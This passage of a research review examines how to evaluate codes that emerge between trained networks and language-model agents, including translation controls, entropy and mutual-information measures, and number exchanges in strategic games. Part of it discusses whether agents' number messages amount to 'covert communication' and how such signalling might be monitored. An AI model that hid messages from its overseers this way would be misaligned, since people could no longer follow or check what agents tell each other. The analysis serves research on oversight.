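The translator rendered one message from the random game as "A table with a laptop and a mouse." The photograph showed a laptop and a monitor on a table, but no mouse. Levy and colleagues attribute the mouse to the translator, which had learned the typical length of captions and added a plausible ending. They chose their published examples from the 1,000 translations with the highest BLEU scores, so such errors look rarer than they are.

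If the translator gives each message a single translation, the English can't carry more information about the photograph than the message does. In the category game, the limit is 6.78 bits, about enough to pick one of 110 equally likely options. A caption about a man riding a skateboard down a street seems to contain far more detail. The translator has to fill in the rest using patterns it learned from captions, and the added detail will often be right because many photographs show common scenes.

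The comparison with untrained agents doesn't settle how much the translator contributed. None of the word sequences counted in those translations occurred in the training captions, compared with 30 to 43 percent for the trained codes, so the output for untrained agents probably didn't even resemble captions. A translator that produced fluent captions of the wrong photographs would beat that baseline too. Other controls would be more informative:

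| Control | What it would show | Reported? |
|---|---|---|
| Messages from untrained agents | Whether the method gets good scores from any messages | Yes |
| Score each translation against another photograph | How much of the score comes from sounding like a caption | No |
| Give each photograph a randomly chosen caption | How well fluent English scores without any message | No |
| Have a person pick the photograph using only the translation | Whether the English keeps what the receiver needs | No |
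| Translate a human caption into the code and give it to the receiver | Whether the translator uses the symbols as the receiver does | No |

Scoring translations against the wrong photographs would be especially easy. The translator learns from messages and captions as separate collections, so reassigning the messages among the photographs would affect only the scores, not the translator's training or output. If BLEU stayed near 9, the scores would come from what the translator had learned about captions, whereas a drop close to zero would mean they had to come from the messages.

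The CLIP scores suggest that the translations capture only part of each scene. Real captions scored 0.29, so the translations cover between 18 and 29 percent of the distance from the untrained baseline to real captions. When the same method translated Chinese captions, its BLEU score was only 5.65, lower than for any of the emergent codes. Levy and colleagues suggest that this may be because Chinese is richer or because they had fewer Chinese captions. But translations of six-symbol messages scored higher than translations of captions that people wrote to describe the photographs, so BLEU is a poor measure of how much meaning survives translation.

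Some evidence of meaning doesn't depend on the translator. For photographs with a single labelled concept, the researchers checked which of 12 broad groups went with each message in an inter-category code. For 67 percent of messages, more than half of the photographs came from one group, and for 23 percent, more than nine-tenths did. This supports the view that messages vary with the subject, but the figures are inflated because a message that occurs only once always counts as perfectly consistent. Shuffling the labels would show by how much.

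For future work, Levy and colleagues propose translating a message into English and back, then testing whether the receiver still understands it. Passing that test would be weak evidence of a correct translation, because back-translation trains the model to recover the message even if the English is wrong. Translating a human caption into the agents' symbols would avoid this problem, since the receiver could succeed only if the translator had matched English words to the right symbols.

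An earlier method judged translations by their effect on a listener. Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017), in *Translating Neuralese*, proposed that two messages mean the same if they lead a listener to the same beliefs about what the speaker sees. Their agents exchanged lists of numbers instead of symbols. For an agent's message z and an English phrase z′, the method calculates

q(z, z′) = average of D(β(z, x) ‖ β(z′, x))

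where x is what the listener sees, β is the probability the listener should give to each possible situation of the speaker, and D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The best translation has the lowest q. For an idealised game with rewards between 0 and 1, the researchers proved that if q is at most D₀, translation costs a rational listener at most √(2D₀) in expected reward. With D₀ = 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2.

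This method needs records of people playing the same game and access to the agents' behaviour, which someone with only a log of messages wouldn't have. But it ties the English to situations in the game, so a fluent phrase that doesn't fit the situation scores poorly.

Andreas and colleagues also explain why the listener's success isn't enough to judge a translation. In their example, one language has a word for hexagon, and another can only say whether a shape has few or many sides. The listener has to pull one lever for large shapes and another for small ones. Translating "hexagon" as "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever but gives it a false belief about the shape. "Many" would be more accurate, even though it works less well in the game. A translation that produces the right action through a false belief misleads anyone who wants to understand what agents tell each other.

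*On Non-interactive Evaluation of Animal Communication Translators* (Paradise, Gruber and Kalai, 2025) proposes a way to test a translator when no reference translation exists. The test is to translate a conversation turn by turn and check whether the translations make more sense in their original order than when shuffled. A translator that invents a plausible sentence for each turn separately should fail. The test can't be used in the photograph game, because each round has only one message, but it could work for agents that exchange several messages about the same task.

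## Do these methods work on codes made up by language models?

Unlike a network trained from scratch, whose symbols start out meaningless to it, a language model has already learned how people use "5" and "red", and it tends to produce some numbers and letters more than others. Its weights usually stay fixed during a game, so it adapts only in context, using a record of earlier rounds included in each prompt. The prompt can also describe what a good code looks like. Talebirad and colleagues told their senders to use the same code for the same object and different codes for different objects, a rule that the networks in earlier experiments had to learn through reward.

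Entropy and mutual information still apply, because the messages are strings of discrete symbols. Choosing controls is harder, because an untrained sender is a useful control for a small network, but a language model with random weights would produce gibberish in any setting. To find out what the game contributes, an experimenter needs to compare the results with those from the same trained model producing the same kind of symbols with nothing to communicate.

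### Low entropy without a message

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100. It answered 42 in 78 percent of calls. Even if the remaining answers had been spread evenly over the other numbers, the entropy would be only 2.2 bits, compared with 6.6 bits for a fair draw. When told not to pick 42, the model picked 37 in 52 percent of calls. Someone who found these answers in a log might mistake them for a code with one dominant symbol, although the model had no one to communicate with.

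The habit is strongest when the model gives one answer per call. On five tasks with a stated target distribution, Jang and colleagues found that an average of about half the probability was in the wrong place when they collected single answers, but only 3 percent was when they asked for a list of examples in one call. The entropy of a model's "random" output therefore depends a lot on how one asks for it.

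Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, avoided sampling error by calculating the probability of each number directly from the models. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, made the distribution of numbers less uniform in all 15 pairs of models that allowed a comparison. Tuned models almost never picked multiples of 10 when choosing a number between 1 and 100. However, *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that sufficiently powerful models can produce fairly random numbers if they use tools or work through the steps of a random number generator.

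Interaction can create further preferences that testing a model on its own would miss. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeatedly paired agents from a population of 24 and rewarded both if they chose the same letter. Each population converged on a single letter. When the whole alphabet was available, that letter was always A, which individual agents already preferred before their first game. When the only options were Q and M, Llama 3.1 agents at first chose M 50.8 percent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. By their third game they chose it 56 percent of the time, and populations tended to settle on M.

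The winning letter doesn't refer to anything, so agreement on a symbol isn't evidence that it has a meaning. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, question whether the agreement emerged from the game at all. When they showed models the rules, most identified a coordination game in which repeating a successful choice is a good strategy. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answer that an agent can't predict which letter will win just by recognising the game. I find this convincing about the choice of letter, but prior knowledge may still partly explain why agents converge so readily.

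### Numbers exchanged in strategic games

The largest study of number codes between language models is *When Numbers Start Talking*, by Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues. Its October 2026 version covers 26,880 plays of four two-player games by GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Whatever the other player does, each player does better by defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma and by cooperating in Harmony. In Stag Hunt, cooperation can bring the best result but is risky, and in Snowdrift, each player would rather the other did the work. Both agents in a pair used the same model, and the prompt told each one to be either cooperative or selfish. Games lasted either one round or ten.

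In some plays the agents exchanged English messages or none at all. In the rest, each agent saw two lists of ten numbers, one for each player, before choosing its action. These lists came from three sources:

- **Instructed messages:** the prompt told the agent to send the other a message made up of ten numbers.
- **The model's own "random" output:** the prompt asked for a random sequence of ten numbers and didn't mention a message.
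- **Injected random numbers:** a computer program generated the lists.

All numbers had at most three digits, in either decimal or hexadecimal notation, which has 16 digits instead of ten. Buscemi and colleagues pooled all the numbers from each game and type of list, calculated their entropy, and divided it by the maximum possible for the number of distinct symbols that appeared. A value of 1 means all those symbols were equally common. The table shows the range across the four games for GPT-4o in one-round play.

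| | Decimal | Hexadecimal |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed messages | 0.394–0.497 | 0.840–0.932 |
| Model's own "random" output | 0.955–0.962 | 0.959–0.962 |
| Injected random numbers | 0.980–0.981 | 0.975–0.978 |

DeepSeek-V3 showed the same order. The order was less clear for Mistral Large and Claude Haiku 4.5, because their "random" output was quite repetitive and in some games overlapped with their instructed messages. But in all 128 comparisons across models, games and formats, the agents' output had lower entropy than the injected numbers.

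This result distinguishes numbers written by a language model from those produced by a random number generator. It doesn't distinguish messages from other model output, because the "random" lists also fell below the injected ones. *FLIPS* (2026) uses such biases to identify which model wrote a sequence. Buscemi and colleagues recommend monitoring the gap between agents' numbers and truly random ones, but a gap could mean only that a model produced the numbers.

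The gap between instructed and "random" lists is better evidence that the instruction to communicate matters. However, the "random" prompt both leaves out the message and adds a request for randomness. A model told just to write ten numbers might also repeat itself. Without testing that third prompt, we can't tell how much of the low entropy comes from the intention to communicate and how much from not being asked to be random.

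Dividing by the maximum also distorts some comparisons. A code that used only two symbols, equally often, would score 1, the same as perfectly random numbers. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the score of GPT-4o's decimal messages rose from 0.394 in one-round games to 0.624 in repeated ones, which Buscemi and colleagues report as an exception to the general trend. But the number of distinct symbols fell from 39 to about 11, going by the other figures in their table, and the entropy hardly changed (2.1 and 2.2 bits). In Harmony, the score fell by more than half, from 0.449 to 0.209, while the entropy fell only from about 1.8 to 1.3 bits.

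### Why so many fives?

The most common decimal symbols were usually numbers from the game's payoffs. In Harmony, both players get 5 if they cooperate, and "5" made up 65.1 percent of the symbols GPT-4o sent in one-round games and 83.4 percent in repeated ones. GPT-4o's most common symbol was also the reward for mutual cooperation in Snowdrift (3) and Stag Hunt (4). Claude Haiku 4.5's most common symbol matched GPT-4o's in each game. For Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3, it was usually 1, which also appears in the payoffs of most of the games.

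The prompt contains only a few numbers, and the models reuse them, which explains the low entropy better than an invented code would. Hexadecimal notation weakens the link to the payoffs, and GPT-4o's five most common hexadecimal symbols made up at most 18 percent of its one-round messages. The other models still used fairly few different hexadecimal symbols, so reusing payoffs can't fully explain the low entropy. In repeated games, the prompt also shows the agents their own earlier messages, and Buscemi and colleagues acknowledge that the agents may be repeating those messages.

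Some exchanges do look meaningful. In 18 of 50 one-round Snowdrift games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent ten 3s and the selfish one replied with ten 5s. In Snowdrift, 5 is the reward for defecting while the other player cooperates, so each agent repeated the reward for the outcome it seemed to prefer. An obvious next step would be to measure the mutual information between messages and the sender's assigned personality, which is the main thing an agent knows that its partner doesn't.

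The January 2026 version of *When Numbers Start Talking* tested only GPT-4o and called these messages "covert communication". The October version calls them instructed signalling, which fits better because the prompt told the agents to send them.

### Do the numbers affect the receiver?

To test for positive listening, Buscemi and colleagues took the most common number in each message and calculated its mutual information with the receiver's choice to cooperate or defect. They did this separately for each combination of model, game, pair of personalities and number format, leaving out combinations in which the agents always made the same choice. They compared each value with the values they got after permuting the messages. The table shows how many combinations were significant at the 5 percent level.

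| | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed messages | 21 of 60 | 29 of 69 |
| Model's own "random" output | 23 of 57 | 12 of 63 |
| Injected random numbers | 0 of 53 | 3 of 61 |

Chance would produce about three significant results per cell. Ten injected numbers rarely have a meaningful "most common" one, so the test was unlikely to find an effect in the last row even if one existed. Buscemi and colleagues therefore repeated the one-round analysis with the average of the ten numbers, which works equally well for all three sources. The difference shrank but remained, with 28 of 117 combinations significant for numbers the agents wrote and 3 of 53 for injected ones.

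In one-round games, "random" output was associated with the receiver's choice as often as instructed messages were. So an association between one agent's output and another's action doesn't show that the first agent was trying to communicate.

I'm also not sure that the test shows an effect on receivers. It pools both members of each pair, and in mixed pairs one receiver is cooperative and the other selfish. Suppose the cooperative agent always sends 3s and cooperates, the selfish agent always sends 5s and defects, and neither reads the other's numbers. The agent receiving 5s then always cooperates and the agent receiving 3s always defects, so message and action share 1 bit of mutual information. Shuffling the messages among all receivers destroys this pattern, so the result is significant. The control wouldn't reveal the problem, because the injected numbers are unrelated to the supposed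 sender's personality.

Buscemi and colleagues argue that personalities are constant within each combination, but this is true of the pair, not of the individual receivers. Their published procedure does not keep the two receivers separate during shuffling. Up to 32 of the 60 testable combinations for instructed messages could be mixed pairs, so this could account for a large part of the result. Testing each role separately would show whether it does. Measuring the causal influence of the messages would be even better, and it is easy with language models because an experimenter can change only the message in the prompt.

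The evidence is clearer that agents read the numbers when they write a reply. In one game, a GPT-4o agent sent the first ten Fibonacci numbers, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. Its partner replied with the same list, minus the first two numbers and plus the next two (89 and 144), and then defected. In another, an agent counted from 1 to 10 and its partner counted back down before defecting. These replies depend on what the other agent sent, but a model can continue a familiar sequence without taking it to mean anything about the game.

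Injected numbers can affect behaviour as well. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, pairs of cooperative Mistral agents cooperated 59 percent of the time when they saw injected numbers and 95 percent of the time otherwise. The permutation test can't detect this because it only compares plays with the same source of numbers, so it only shows whether it matters which numbers an agent sees.

Stag Hunt best shows how little an outsider can predict from the messages. In 18 of 50 games between a cooperative and a selfish GPT-4o agent, the cooperative agent sent ten 4s and the selfish one sent ten 3s. The cooperative agent then cooperated in nine of these games and defected in the other nine. It had the same instructions and saw the same numbers each time, so the difference must come from the random sampling of its answer. The 4s don't reveal the agent's next move, though they may still reflect its personality.

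Buscemi and colleagues claim only that receivers are sensitive to features of the messages, and say they haven't found a shared semantic code. Given the mixed pairs, even the first claim needs another test.

### When measures disagree

In these strategic games, the agents have no particular fact to convey, so there is no correct dictionary to look for. The signaling game that Talebirad and colleagues used is closer to the earlier experiments. A sender sees four of eight objects, which differ in colour, shape and size, and sends a message about one of them. The receiver sees the same four and guesses which one the sender meant, so random guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. Both agents used gpt-5.4-mini and were told the correct answer after each of the 200 rounds.

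The experiment compared five kinds of memory. Every agent saw the last 20 rounds. Four of the designs added a longer-lasting record: a public table of successful messages, a private notebook of up to 150 words that the agent rewrote each round, a private list with ten slots, or the same list plus a general note. The results table gives averages over three runs for the last 50 rounds, with messages of three symbols from an alphabet of three. The mutual information is the highest value among the nine pairs of a message position and an attribute, and the maximum possible is 1 bit.

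| Memory in addition to the last 20 rounds | Accuracy | Topographic similarity | Highest mutual information (bits) | Objects that share a message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 0.35 | 0.939 | 75% |
| Public table | 83% | 0.00 | 0.527 | 25% |
| Private notebook | 65% | 0.00 | 0.451 | 25% |
| Ten slots | 53% | 0.18 | 0.359 | 63% |
| Ten slots and a note | 46% | 0.12 | 0.322 | 46% |

The agents with no additional memory scored best on both mutual information and topographic similarity, but three-quarters of their objects shared a message with another object, more than in any other design. The agents with the public table were the most accurate, yet their topographic similarity was zero. They had apparently built a list of arbitrary names, which works well when there are only eight objects.

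The mutual information figures are less impressive than they look, because a sender that gave each object a fixed message at random would average about 0.6 bits for the best of the nine pairs. This baseline is high because there are only eight objects and nine chances to find a match. Four of the five designs fall below it. The remaining figure, 0.939, is well above it, so in those runs one position seems to have encoded one attribute.

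A simple example shows how a code can have such a high value when so many objects share messages. Suppose the sender says AAA for every red object and BBB for every blue one. Each position then has 1 bit of mutual information with colour, but every object shares its message with three others. The receiver would be right about 49 percent of the time, because colour usually rules out some of the four candidates. If the messages also gave the shape, every object would still share its message with one other, but the receiver would be right 79 percent of the time. The share of ambiguous objects therefore understates how well a code works in this game, and the highest mutual information can overstate it.

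*What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) distinguishes between messages that can't hold enough information, senders that leave out what matters, and receivers that misuse what they get. Talebirad and colleagues found that senders' ambiguity caused more trouble than receivers' mistakes in their game. Most senders used six or fewer distinct messages for the eight objects, and receivers interpreted these messages nearly as well as any fixed dictionary would have allowed.

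Agents did better with more possible messages, up to a point. With eight messages for eight objects, they averaged 54 percent accuracy with or without a notebook. If two objects got the same message early on, both agents had to find and agree on the unused message, and they rarely did. With 25 possible messages, accuracy was 87 percent with a notebook and 75 percent without. These averages come from eight runs and three runs respectively, and many of the other settings had only one run, so small differences mean little.

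N-gram counts can be ambiguous too. Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and Verhoef (2024), in *Searching for Structure*, gave Llama 3 agents random names such as "watopo" for groups of one to three coloured shapes. As the agents played a signaling game, topographic similarity rose and n-gram diversity (the share of n-grams that are distinct) fell. Building names from reusable parts should produce both changes, and the agents did build names this way in the most structured run. Names for single shapes usually ended in "su" and names for pairs in "pepi", although colours had no clear marker.

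But n-gram diversity also falls when agents use the same name for different things. On average, only 62 percent of the names agents produced for the 27 possible groups were distinct. The researchers then had new agents learn from the names of earlier ones, for eight generations. N-gram diversity fell further, but topographic similarity didn't rise significantly, and the share of distinct names dropped from 71 to 52 percent. Falling n-gram diversity is therefore a sign of structure only if the names stay distinct. The names also got longer, while those in comparable experiments with people usually get shorter. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) notes that a language passed from learner to learner comes to reflect the learners' own biases, so these patterns may tell us more about Llama 3 than about the task.

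Codes can also collapse completely when language models learn by reward, as small networks do. In a pilot, Capone trained two copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small language model, on the game in which one agent tells another how to transform a coloured grid. The code collapsed in all eight runs, including the four that began with simple rules, a method that had prevented collapse in small networks. Adding the term that favours different messages for different inputs produced an informative code in seven of eight cases, but the agents solved only 6 to 8 percent of new three-step rules.

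### What private notebooks add

Language-model agents can write down what they think the symbols mean, which is evidence that small networks can't provide. In one run with two-symbol messages, the sender wrote in its notebook, "A=red, B=small, C=blue, D=circle, E=square". It also wrote that colour and shape came first and that size should be used only if needed. An analyst would have had trouble finding this last rule with the usual methods. Talebirad and colleagues, for example, calculated topographic similarity from each object's most common message, which hides any variation that depends on the other three candidates.

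The results of this run fit the sender's notebook. Messages that gave only colour and shape would let the receiver succeed 79 percent of the time, and the agents reached 88 percent, as one might expect if the sender sometimes added the size. The receiver's notebook, however, listed whole messages with the objects they stood for and had no entries for single symbols. The code was compositional for the sender but a list of names for the receiver, so reading only one notebook would be misleading about what the two agents shared.

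A notebook is better evidence than an explanation a model gives afterwards, because the agent sees the notebook again in the next round and can act on it. With 64 possible messages and only the last ten rounds in view, accuracy was 94 percent with a notebook and 34 percent without, although these figures come from single runs. But an agent can benefit from a notebook without following every entry. Talebirad and colleagues also found that some senders kept reassigning the same message to different objects, so an entry from round 100 may be wrong by round 150.

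Other notes contained almost nothing about the code. In the design with ten slots and a note, the notes had settled by round 30 into general reminders, such as to reuse confirmed messages, that only repeated the prompt's instructions. The researchers had hoped for insights such as "position 1 encodes color".

The entries are easy to test because each one predicts what the sender will do. An experimenter could count how often the notebook from one round correctly predicts the messages in the next twenty. To find out whether the sender relies on an entry, the experimenter could swap the letters that stand for red and blue and see whether the messages change to match. The experimenter would also have to remove the recent rounds from the prompt or swap their letters, because the sender could otherwise copy the old code from them. Talebirad and colleagues read the notebooks but didn't edit them,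 so it is unclear how closely the agents followed them.
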